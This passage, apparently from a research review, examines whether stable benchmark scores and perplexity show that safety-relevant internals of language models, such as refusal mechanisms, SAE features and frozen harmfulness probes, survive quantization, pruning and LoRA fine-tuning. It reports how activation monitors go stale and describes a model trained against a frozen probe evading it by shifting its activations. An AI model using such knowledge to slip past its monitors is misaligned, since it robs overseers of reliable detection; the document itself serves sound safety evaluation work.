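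With a margin of 2 points and the 17.66% churn of the maths comparison, the required $n$ is 2,730, nearly three times the number of problems in the test. For MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test with a typical churn of 14%, it is 2,164. Treating the two runs as independent samples instead of pairing them would raise the MMLU figure to 7,727. With pairing, halving the margin to 1 point quadruples it to 8,656. These are minimums, because any true difference between the models leaves less of the margin for sampling error.

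Singh audited 16 published claims from method papers, model descriptions and vendor documentation, and found that none declared a numerical margin in advance or released the individual answers for the tasks it relied on. Singh considers the claims under-supported but doesn't call any of them false, and proposes that developers declare a margin, run the paired test, report churn, compare their sample size with the one required and release the individual answers. Developers also need to keep the scoring fixed, because on one unchanged model, changing the rule for extracting the final answer from the text moved accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%.

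These tools would give claims about overall accuracy a sound statistical basis, but they don't certify the parts. Destroying the refusal mechanism lowered the score by half a point, well within a 2-point margin, so the updated model could correctly pass as equivalent. Under the dilution formula, a model could also pass after losing any part that matters on fewer than 2% of items. Certifying equivalence within half a point would take about 30,000 items under Singh's formula at the typical churn of 12%, and a part that matters on one item in a thousand could still fail unnoticed.

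### What a clean test record proves

Instead of watching the average, evaluators can test the part directly and count its failures. Suppose it gets through $n$ independent trials without one. If its true failure rate is $q$, the probability of such a clean record is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that the record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

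This is the rule of three. It is a poor approximation for very small $n$, so the exact formula is better there. Before the update, the model had refused all five harmful requests in the benchmark. By the exact formula, that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

The table shows how many clean trials each bound requires, and how many randomly chosen benchmark items are needed to supply them if only 0.5% of items involve the part.

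| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials of the part | Benchmark items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 60,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 600,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 600 million |

Showing with 95% confidence that a part fails less than 1 time in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials if none fail, and about 4,700 if one does. The trials also have to be independent and resemble the inputs the part will receive in use. Thirty paraphrases each of 100 harmful requests aren't 3,000 independent trials, because a filter that misses one version of a request will probably miss many of the others.

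Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. Some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability below $10^{-9}$ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that this requirement was the immediate trigger for their work on the subject. By the rule of three, demonstrating such a low failure probability through testing takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take over three centuries. In their original paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), they observe that developers of the most critical software usually don't rigorously demonstrate that it meets its requirements.

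Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered two ways around the problem and rejected both. The first is to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs, but they found that this still takes too much testing. The second is to run several separately written programs and rely on them not to fail together. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail on the same case only once in a million. But testing can't establish that independence at such low failure rates. A developer who stacks two AI safety filters and multiplies their miss rates would face the same difficulty, since a prompt that gets past one may well get past the other.

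However, Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Many AI components also have much looser requirements than flight controls. A few hundred well-chosen prompts can show whether a probe flags at least 70% of harmful requests, and a few thousand can check a false-alarm rate of 1%.

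*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes using statistical testing to certify AI systems without access to their internals. A regulator would set an acceptable failure probability and a range of inputs, and testers would then calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The method makes many small random changes to an input and records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. It then fits a normal distribution to those values and uses the tail to estimate the probability of failure. This can estimate failure rates too low for the testers to observe directly, but only if the fitted curve is accurate far from the data. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the normal distribution doesn't always fit, for example with some language-model inputs containing random typing errors.

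The method combines results across inputs using Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its true value. At 95% confidence its one-sided margin is $\sqrt{\ln 20/(2n)}$, so a margin of 1 in 1,000 takes about 1.5 million inputs, compared with 3,000 trials without a failure under the rule of three. The method also excludes deliberate attacks, which is a serious gap for safety filters because an attacker doesn't draw prompts at random and can keep repeating one that works.

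### When later layers make up for the damage

In the cases so far, the broken part changes the answer to every item that depends on it. In a transformer, later layers can partly compensate for damage to an earlier one, which reduces $d$, sometimes to zero.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this on a language model with 7 billion parameters. They ablated one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from a different prompt. They then measured the logit of the model's preferred next word, which is the word's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. Across 1,209 factual prompts, when the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some later attention layers contributed more than usual, and other layers that normally lower the preferred word's score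 lowered it less.

Suppose the correct word leads its nearest rival by 2 points, and the damaged layer had been contributing 3 points to the correct word's score. Without compensation, the correct word would fall behind. If later layers restore 70% of the loss, its score falls by only 0.9 points, so it still leads and the benchmark still marks the answer correct.

The effect also occurs when the damage is smaller than a whole layer. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, in models from several families. The models partially compensated on ordinary text, but the amount varied greatly from one word to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head. An average over many prompts would therefore hide some cases with no repair. Normalization alone may account for 30%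 of the compensation. Removing a head's contribution tends to shorten the residual stream vector, so the normalization step divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains.

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, examined the internal state directly in ten models. Guda excluded the direction of the predicted word, took the few remaining directions along which activations differed most between prompts, and rotated the activations within them about an eighth of the way through the network. Guda left the later layers unchanged, whereas the proofs adjust them to match the rotation. The rotation turned this part of the activation by 101.7° on average. By the second-to-last layer, the angle had fallen to between 0.19° and 1.72° in the seven dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Recovery was weaker in the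 three mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights. The largest remaining angles were 4.70° on simple questions and about 30° on a more varied set of prompts, both in GPT-OSS 120B.

Some of that recovery may not be repair, because later layers could add enough to the residual stream to outweigh an early disturbance without correcting it. Either way, a probe that reads a layer soon after the rotation would receive badly distorted activations even though the output had hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether compensation restores the missing internal features or only their effect on the next word. If it restores only the effect, a probe that relies on those features would fail even in a later layer.

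Later layers can't always compensate for a fault. When Guda applied the rotation about 70% of the way through the network and repeated it for every new token, the first generated token changed on 64% of prompts. Guda argues that benchmarks measure only a small part of a model's computation, since most directions in the residual stream have little direct influence on the next word. But scrambling those directions early in the network left only 6.1% of outputs unchanged, so severe damage there can change the text. All three studies used artificial faults, so they don't show how often compression or fine-tuning causes damage that later layers can hide.

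### Composite safety scores

A single score on a safety benchmark also has the dilution problem, because safety covers many behaviours and the score averages over them.

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) audited HELM Safety, which combines five datasets into one score. Four of them plausibly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. Three of those four were saturated, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%, so they barely distinguished the models. Only the fourth, HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%, varied enough to analyse item by item.

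The researchers then tested whether a single tendency to refuse could explain which of 81 models passed which of HarmBench's 398 items. They fitted statistical models that give each AI model one or more abilities and each item a difficulty, then used them to predict results they had held back. The best version with a single ability had a log-loss of 0.322 (lower is better). Using separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text reduced it to 0.258. They conclude that HarmBench's score blends several tendencies. The result applies to those 81 models, many of them related, and it doesn't show that each tendency has its own mechanism inside the network.

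HarmBench has 56 items on chemical and biological harm, 14% of the total. If HELM Safety's five datasets count equally, the dilution formula implies that a model that stopped refusing all 56 would lose at most 2.8 points on the overall score. If it also began to refuse 56 copyright requests that it used to fulfil, its HarmBench score wouldn't change. Adding more items in the same proportions wouldn't reveal the failure, but reporting each category separately would.

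Outsiders need the result for each item to find a failure that the average hides. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that publishing these results should be the norm, since every benchmark run already produces them and evaluators routinely discard them after calculating the average. The paper's public archive, OpenEval, contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. One objection is contamination, the risk that developers will train future models on the published questions. To compare two versions of a model, though, outsiders would need only a list of item numbers, categories and right-or-wrong marks, so the questions could stay private.

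### Choosing items that depend on the part

For a part with a known job, choosing better items usually helps detect a failure more than adding items does. Replacing the 1,000 general questions with 200 harmful requests raises $p$ from 0.005 to 1, so destroying the refusal mechanism reduces the score to zero. Even a decline from 90% to 80% would mean 20 lost refusals, and with no gains to offset them, the p-value would be about 0.000002.

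Better items can also expose some of the damage that later layers compensate for. In the logit example, the correct word kept its lead because it had been ahead by 2 points and lost only 0.9. On an item where it led by 0.5, the same loss would have changed the answer. Evaluators can look for items that the original model only just gets right, or record the logits, which can change even when the answer doesn't. Neither method detects the damage if later layers restore the output completely.

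When evaluators select prompts to test a particular part, the result no longer estimates how often that part will fail in ordinary use. To estimate that, they need prompts that resemble real traffic, or they have to reweight the results by how common each kind of prompt is. Selecting the right prompts also requires knowing what the part does. If an update has disabled refusals in Portuguese, testing harmful requests in English won't reveal the failure, however many requests evaluators use.

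## Compression experiments: stable scores, altered features

While the self-repair experiments used faults that researchers introduced deliberately, compression is an ordinary change that developers make before release. They expect the model's answers to stay about the same, so compression is a realistic test of whether the internals stay the same too.

### Rounding weights and removing them

Round-to-nearest is the simplest kind of quantization. With $b$ bits, each weight becomes a whole number between $-2^{b-1}$ and $2^{b-1}-1$, so four bits allow −8 to 7. The method takes the weights that feed one output of a layer, divides the largest of them (ignoring signs) by the top whole number to get a step size $s$, and moves every weight to the nearest multiple of $s$:

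$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{b-1}-1}.$$

Suppose the weights are 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.04. With four bits, the step is 0.70/7 = 0.1, and the weights become 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0. With eight bits, the step is about 0.0055, and no weight changes by more than 0.0015. Removing one bit roughly doubles the step.

Pruning sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. If four weights have sizes 0.70, 0.33, 0.12 and 0.04, magnitude pruning at 50% sparsity (half the weights set to zero) removes the last two. Another method, Wanda, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input. If the input to the smallest weight is usually around 10 and the other inputs are around 1, the scores are 0.70, 0.33, 0.12 and 0.40. Wanda would keep the smallest weight and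 remove the weights of size 0.33 and 0.12.

Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, explain why this matters for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the original model. They define perturbation energy as the average squared change that pruning makes to a layer's output. In the example, if the inputs vary independently around zero, magnitude pruning gives $0.12^2 \times 1^2 + 0.04^2 \times 10^2 \approx 0.17$, and Wanda gives $0.33^2 + 0.12^2 \approx 0.12$. They prove an upper limit on the SAE's reconstruction error after pruning, and this limit rises with perturbation energy. The limit covers only the average error, and they point out that an SAE can score 0.99 overall while 5% of its features misbehave.

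Developers usually accept a compressed model if its perplexity or its accuracy stays close to the original's, according to Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*. Von Rad, Cao and Geiger, in *UNICOMP*, add that studies comparing compression methods rely mainly on benchmarks of knowledge. Perplexity is popular partly because it needs no answer key. If the model gave probability $p_t$ to the token that actually came next at position $t$, then over $N$ tokens

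$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_t\right).$$

Perplexity can stay the same after compression even if the model predicts some tokens better and others worse. For example, a model that gives probability 1/4 to each of two tokens has a perplexity of 4. If compression changes those probabilities to 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is still 4.

### What rounding did to SAE features

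Duan compared the effects of rounding on perplexity and on internal features in two models, Pythia-70M and the much larger Gemma-2-2B. For each model, Duan ran the same text through the original and rounded versions (200,000 tokens for Pythia and 500,000 for Gemma), then used a frozen, publicly available SAE trained on the full-precision version to translate both sets of activations into features. Since the SAE and the tokens were the same, any difference came from the rounding. As a check, Duan compared the original model with itself and found no drift.

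Duan scored each feature by the Pearson correlation between its activations before and after rounding, compared token by token. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly in step. Duan counted a feature as survived above 0.9, degraded between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged below 0.5. Excluding features that fired on at most one token in a thousand left 7,144 active features in Gemma and 5,688 in Pythia.

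| Bits per weight | Gemma: perplexity | Gemma: survived | Gemma: degraded | Gemma: damaged | Pythia: perplexity | Pythia: survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% | +1.0% | 98.3% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% | +2.3% | 86.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% | +14.7% | 62.4% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% | +71.2% | 38.0% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% | +371.1% | 14.5% |

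Lower perplexity is better, so anyone choosing by perplexity would prefer the 7-bit Gemma to both the 8-bit version and the original, even though 18.7% of the 7-bit model's active features had degraded. At 6 bits, perplexity rose by 4%, which many developers might accept, but barely half of the active features remained intact. Most of the affected features were degraded but not destroyed, and none of Gemma's active features fell below 0.5 until Duan went down to 5 bits.

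Pythia also shows that a single score for a whole model doesn't measure differences between its layers. The table gives the results for layer 4, where 62.4% of the features survived with 6-bit weights. When Duan repeated the test at layer 2, 99.95% survived. Perplexity had risen by 14.7% in both cases because the model was the same. Gupte and colleagues also found differences between layers when they pruned four models of up to 9 billion parameters, with the middle layers being the most sensitive. The same rise in perplexity can therefore leave the features a detector uses nearly intact or alter many of them, depending on which layer the detector reads.

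Features with weak activations were the least likely to survive compression. Among the quarter of Gemma's features with the highest peak activations, 92% survived 6-bit rounding, compared with 5% in the lowest quarter. Duan used four simple statistics of the original model to predict which features would survive, with an AUROC of 0.97. Magnitude pruning damaged largely the same features as rounding when Duan matched the two on perplexity. An auditor could therefore list the vulnerable features before compressing the model and test those first.

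### How solid the perplexity result is

The claim that 7-bit Gemma improved calls for caution because perplexity depends on how the text is divided. Duan computed it in blocks of 256 tokens, with no context carried over between blocks, and got 458.5 for the original Gemma. A second method, which let the model see up to 2,048 tokens at a time, gave 46.4. Under the second method the 6-bit model also improved, by 3.5%, but under the first it got 4.0% worse. The feature correlations don't involve perplexity, so they don't depend on which method is used.

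Even a perplexity of 46.4 is high. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) measured 17.7 on the same text collection for Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model, though the comparison is rough because the two models split text into tokens differently. The 7-bit improvement recurred on five random subsets of the text, so it isn't an accident of which text was sampled. But it might be peculiar to a model that is predicting badly in this set-up, and Duan doesn't establish the cause. Leaving the improvement aside, the table shows that similar rises in Gemma's perplexity went with very different amounts of feature degradation. When perplexity rose by 2.6%, 0.9% of features degraded, and when it rose by 4.0%, 48.7% did.

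The survival figures also depend on the cut-off. Gemma's median correlation at 6 bits was 0.903, so a cut-off of 0.9 splits its features almost in half. At 6 bits, 62.4% of Pythia's features survive with that cut-off, but 80.1% would survive with a cut-off of 0.8 and 44.4% with one of 0.95.

The 18.7% figure should not be assumed to hold for a large commercial model with a different quantizer. Both models Duan tested are tiny by current standards. Duan also simulated plain rounding, and more careful methods such as GPTQ and AWQ might do less damage at the same number of bits. The study used perplexity in place of benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether a maths or coding score would have changed. Even in small models, though, the result is a counterexample to the assumption that stable perplexity means stable features.

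### Which features survive pruning

Borobia and colleagues studied pruning in three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Their main method, unlike Duan's, was to train a new SAE on each pruned model and look in it for the original model's features. A feature counted as surviving if it and some feature in the new SAE were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

At 30% sparsity, 79.4% of Gemma 2's features survived Wanda, but only 21.3% survived magnitude pruning. Perplexity rose from 410 to 489 under Wanda and to 2,359 under magnitude pruning, so in this case a developer who chose the method with lower perplexity would also have preserved more features.

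Rare features survived much more often than common ones. When the researchers removed the smallest 30% of the weights in Gemma 3 1B, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 14.6% of the most common fifth. They suggest that common features are more vulnerable because they share their weights with many others. This would be good for safety, because a feature for something like a request for nerve agents is likely to be rare.

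Another possible explanation is how the SAEs were trained. Two SAEs trained on the same unpruned model from different random starts shared fewer than 4% of their features by this measure. Matches of 50% to 80% between the original and the pruned model are therefore hard to explain unless both SAEs began from the same random start. Rare features would stay closest to that start because training adjusts them less often. Some of the apparent survival may come from this shared start. Duan's method avoids the problem by using a single frozen SAE, and in Duan's data too, features that fired often were more likely to fail. So the pattern probably holds, although Duan found peak activation a better predictor than rarity.

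Borobia and colleagues also tried a frozen SAE, the official one for Gemma 3 1B. It left 1.1% of the variance in the original model's activations unexplained, and 2.4% after Wanda pruning at 50% sparsity. They conclude that people who prune with Wanda can keep using their existing SAEs. But pruning had also raised the model's perplexity from 64 to 34,020, so it could hardly predict text any more. An SAE can evidently reconstruct a ruined model's activations quite well, so its reconstruction score does not certify the host model, just as the host's perplexity does not certify the SAE's features.

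### Whether a changed feature is a failed one

Borobia and colleagues took the 100 features that best survived pruning and the 100 that survived worst, switched them off one at a time, and measured how far the model's next-word probabilities moved, using KL divergence (zero means no change). The experiment bears on whether "18.7% of features degraded" means that 18.7% of the model's parts broke. It also bears on whether the model needed the features that changed, which a defender of the compressed model might deny.

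The two groups had almost the same effect on the output. In the original Gemma 3, the average effect was 0.695 for the features that survived pruning best and 0.696 for those that survived worst, and the largest gap in six comparisons was 1.2%. The researchers conclude that a feature's geometric survival doesn't predict its causal importance. If they are right, the defender's reply fails, because the altered features mattered as much as the others. The first reading fails too, because a feature can look very different after pruning and still have its full effect on the output.

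However, the experiment has a likely flaw. To switch off a feature, the researchers passed the activation through the SAE, set the feature to zero and put the reconstruction back into the model. Their SAE for Gemma 3 kept only 64 of its 9,216 features for each token, so the average feature is inactive on more than 99% of tokens, and switching off an inactive feature changes nothing. The average effect of 0.695 is therefore implausibly large. Most of it probably comes from the reconstruction, which missed 36.7% of the variance and replaced the original activation whichever feature was off. If so, the two groups would look alike even if one mattered far more. Measuring the effect of the reconstruction with no feature switched off, and subtracting it, would settle this.

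A concept detector should be judged by whether it still detects its concept after compression. The toy example below has two legal tokens and three others, and the system flags any token on which the "legal text" feature reaches 5.

| | Legal tokens | Other tokens | Correlation with original | Duan's category | Legal tokens flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 8 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | | 2 of 2 |
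| Blurred | 4, 9 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.81 | Degraded | 1 of 2 |
| Shrunk by 60% | 4, 3.2 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | Survived | 0 of 2 |

The feature in the last row counts as "surviving" even though it flags nothing, because correlation, like AUROC, ignores changes of scale. The degraded feature still flags one legal token, and with the threshold lowered to 3 it would flag both without a false alarm. Duan's categories can therefore overstate or understate how well a feature works as a detector. This is consistent with Duan's separate finding that quantization mostly left frozen probes intact. Duan names tests of steering, auditing and other safety uses as the next step.

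*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) identified 30 components that seemed critical for refusing harmful requests. When the researchers removed them from a model already pruned to 50% sparsity, it refused 32.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% after they removed components at random. A model can keep its safety behaviour after damage to a part labelled "safety-critical" if other parts do the same work.

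Some apparent changes aren't changes at all. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, looked at the refusal direction, which researchers estimate by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. Two estimates from different prompts will differ slightly even in the same model. With $n$ prompts of each kind, divided into two halves, the expected cosine between the halves' estimates is about

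$$\frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d},$$

where $d$ is the length of the activation vector and $\rho$ is the distance between the two averages relative to the spread of the activations. For Qwen2.5-1.5B with 89 prompts of each kind, this comes to 0.982. Varshney found a cosine of 0.965 between the original refusal direction and the one at 4 bits, below the 0.980 that two halves reached within the 4-bit model, by a margin larger than the noise. The direction had really turned, by roughly 15 degrees. At 8 bits the cosine was 0.9999, and Varshney detected no movement. An earlier study had reported 0.996 as a sign that the refusal direction survives quantization, but without the number of prompts a reader can't tell whether that is high or low. And a turn of 15 degrees is still a fact about geometry. It doesn't say how many harmful requests the model now answers.

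### Failed outputs with readable internals

Compression can also degrade a model's outputs while leaving the information inside it. In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) pruned a small neural network that classifies traffic from internet-connected devices into 34 types, one harmless and 33 kinds of attack. Removing 80% of the weights in every layer cut accuracy from 70.8% to 55.2%, but some types fared much worse. Macro-F1, which scores each type separately and gives all 34 equal weight, fell by half, from 0.542 to 0.271. In one of the models, detection of one kind of flooding attack dropped from 68% to zero.

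A cruder test that checked only whether the network labels attacks as attacks of some kind would have missed this. The network's F1 score on that test rose slightly, from 0.969 to 0.972, even though the share of harmless traffic it flagged rose from 32% to 82%. The score could rise because only about 5% of the records are harmless, as the published rates imply.

Biswas then fitted a new linear probe for each type of traffic that the pruned network no longer recognised. Every probe reached an AUROC above 0.908, and the average was only 0.007 lower than on the original network. The pruned network still distinguished the attacks internally, but its output no longer reflected the distinction properly. Refitting just the last layer brought macro-F1 back to 0.526. Recomputing the statistics in the normalization layers, without changing any weights, brought it to within 0.039 of the original network's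 score. The cause was the first layer, where pruning left only 38 of 192 weights and nearly half of the filters received no input. When Biswas left that layer alone and pruned the rest as before, macro-F1 fell by just 0.013.

A collapsed score doesn't prove that a probe on the same network has lost its signal. Biswas trained the probes on the pruned network, which shows that the information is still there, but a deployed probe that stays frozen might fail because it reads from the wrong place, as in the rotation example.

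The same split can appear in language models between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous conference submission, *Frozen input-harm probes under compression*, which reports that a frozen probe for harmful prompts can keep its AUROC on a compressed model that has stopped refusing them. The submission also reports that under 2:4 pruning, which zeroes two of every four neighbouring weights, the probe flags fewer prompts at a fixed threshold. It is still under review, so these findings are provisional, but *Silent Alarm* (2026) found a similar pattern in two Qwen models. Under quantization, an internal measure of danger recognition barely changed, while a broader safety margin, which also accounts for the model's tendency to comply, shrank.

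Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested refusals directly and found that in ten of the cases studied, a quantized model kept acceptable quality scores while its refusals deteriorated materially. A second AI judge confirmed all ten. Varshney puts the drop in refusals under 4-bit quantization at 12 to 68 percentage points. Four kinds of internal probe did not identify the dangerous cases, so Kadadekar relies on behavioural tests.

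Evaluators therefore have to send a compressed model harmful requests and count its refusals, keeping them separate from broken outputs. In the vision-language study, pruning to 50% made the model comply with fewer harmful requests, mainly because more of its outputs had broken down. An evaluator who counted every answer without harmful content as a refusal would have recorded an improvement in safety.

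## Fine-tuning experiments: probes that stop separating harmful from harmless

Fine-tuning is meant to change a model's answers, while compression is meant to preserve them, so there is less reason to expect a frozen probe to keep working after fine-tuning. Duan's June 2026 study of activation monitors tested the same probes after both kinds of update.

### Two models, four monitors, twelve updates

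Duan trained linear probes for four tasks on two open-weight chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The harmfulness probe separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the privacy probe is meant to detect concrete personal details in otherwise similar text. The high-stakes probe uses prompts built from templates, with high-stakes and low-stakes versions of the same topics. The refusal-compliance probe uses XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe questions resemble unsafe ones. Each task had up to 1,000 labelled prompts, with 70% for training and the rest for testing.

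Each probe reads the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, at one of six layers. Duan trained five probes for each layer, each on a different 85% of the training prompts, then froze them and scored them on the same test prompts before and after each update.

Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization. Six more came from LoRA, which keeps the original weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

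$$W' = W + BA.$$

Duan used a rank of 16, so $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1%. Duan trained one adapter (a set of these thin matrices) for general instructions, one for refusing harmful requests and one for rewriting text to remove personal information. Each counted as two updates, because Duan tested it both as a separate add-on and merged into the weights. The last update was a safety adapter made with QLoRA, which trains a LoRA adapter on top of a model already quantized to 4 bits.

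Each cell combines one host, monitor, update, layer and probe version, which gives 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 cells. Three of the quantization methods were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520. Duan set two criteria for a stale probe before the full run: a big drop, meaning that AUROC falls by at least 0.05, and an operational failure, meaning that AUROC is below 0.70. Every cell started with an AUROC of 0.75 or higher.

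### Quantization spared the probes and fine-tuning didn't

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit and 4-bit rounding (bitsandbytes) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
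| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast holds at any cut-off between 0.03 and 0.07, not only at 0.05. Across that range, fewer than 7% of quantization cells had a big drop, compared with more than 35% in each fine-tuning row. Separate and merged adapters damaged almost exactly the same cells, so the cause is the change in the weights, not how the system runs the adapter.

The percentages look more precise than they are. All 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from eight trained adapters, four for each host, and Duan calculated the confidence interval for LoRA (40% to 47%) as if 720 related cells were independent. When Duan trained the safety adapter three times from different random seeds, the median change in AUROC varied by up to 0.024, about two-thirds the size of a median fall of 0.037.

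Duan calls QLoRA the most damaging update and suspects this is because it adapts an already quantized model. But the QLoRA row contains only a safety adapter, while the LoRA rows average over three adapters with different purposes. A later experiment on two Qwen models made roughly the fairer comparison, safety QLoRA against safety LoRA, and found no consistent difference.

The four monitors differed as much as the updates did:

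| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

These figures include the quantized hosts, which make up a third of the cells but account for only 16 of the 768 big drops. However those 16 are divided among the probes, the share of fine-tuned cells with a big drop is at least half for the harmfulness probe, at least 82% for the privacy probe, and at most 12% for the refusal-compliance probe.

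Duan suggests that personal details are a narrow feature that fine-tuning displaces easily, and notes that two of the seven fine-tuning updates directly retrained how the model handles text containing them. The privacy probe also started closest to the 0.70 limit, which would raise its rate of operational failures.

The stability of the refusal-compliance probe is surprising, since the safety adapter retrained refusals. Duan takes this as a sign that retraining a behaviour needn't break the probe that monitors it. The probe's name is slightly inaccurate, though, because XSTest prompts are labelled by whether they are unsafe, not by whether the model refuses them.

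Duan doesn't report how the updated hosts scored on any benchmark, so the study shows that the probes failed but not that they failed while benchmark scores stayed stable. An adapter this small might well have left a general knowledge score almost unchanged, but it might also have lowered the score enough for a developer to notice a problem.

To help developers who can't retest everything, Duan trained a model to predict the fall in each cell from facts known beforehand, such as the layer, the type of update and the probe's original AUROC. For families of update absent from the training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual falls, compared with 0.58 for the best lookup table of past averages. For an unfamiliar host, the model's advantage almost vanished (0.67 against 0.64). The study had only two hosts, so the training data contained little information about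 what carries over from one to another.

### Moved or erased

To find out whether the updated hosts had lost the monitored properties or only moved them, Duan trained new probes on those hosts in 42 cells and computed the share of the loss they recovered:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A_{\text{refit}} - A_{\text{frozen}}}{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{frozen}}}.$$

If a probe's score falls from 0.95 to 0.85 and its replacement reaches 0.948, recovery is 0.098/0.10, or 98%. Duan's median recovery was 98.1%, so in most of these cells a linear probe could still separate the two classes about as well as before, but the frozen probe was using the wrong direction.

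This rules out wholesale erasure, but it doesn't prove that the same representation moved. The words of the prompt are still there after an update, and a new probe trained on fresh labels could be relying on a different cue in them. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* provides more evidence for movement. A model trained against a frozen probe evaded it by shifting its activations across the decision boundary, while the harmful feature stayed linearly readable. Routine updates don't train a model against a probe, so the experiment shows only that such a shift is possible.

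### Realignment without labels

If fine-tuning has moved the information in the same way for all prompts, engineers can move it back without knowing which prompts are harmful. The quarter-turn example had a harmful prompt at $(3, 1)$ and a benign one at $(1, -3)$. Suppose a probe flags any prompt whose first entry is at least 2, and fine-tuning turns all activations by about 37°, so that $(1, 0)$ becomes $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0, 1)$ becomes $(-0.6, 0.8)$. The harmful prompt moves to $(1.8, 2.6)$, where the probe misses it, and the benign prompt moves to $(2.6, -1.8)$, where the probe flags it. Realignment then takes three steps.

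1. Run a set of unlabelled prompts through the old host and the new one, and record both activations, $h_i$ and $h'_i$, at the probe's layer.
2. Fit a matrix $A$ that turns the new activations back into the old ones, for example by minimizing $\sum_i \lVert A h'_i - h_i \rVert^2$. In the toy case, the pairs for $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are enough, and $A$ is a turn of 37° in the opposite direction.
3. For each incoming prompt, multiply the new host's activation by $A$ and give the result to the frozen probe.

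The map returns the two prompts to their old positions, so the probe gives its old scores. A single map works for every probe at that layer. Engineers can build it into a probe's weights, as they can with a known rotation, so it adds no computation at run time. However, they need the old host or its stored activations on the same prompts.

In a real network the map is only approximate. Shire and Kim point out that Duan doesn't name the fitting method, so they tried ridge regression, which penalizes large entries in the map, and a pure rotation. Both methods kept the probe's ranking but often left the false-alarm rate off target.

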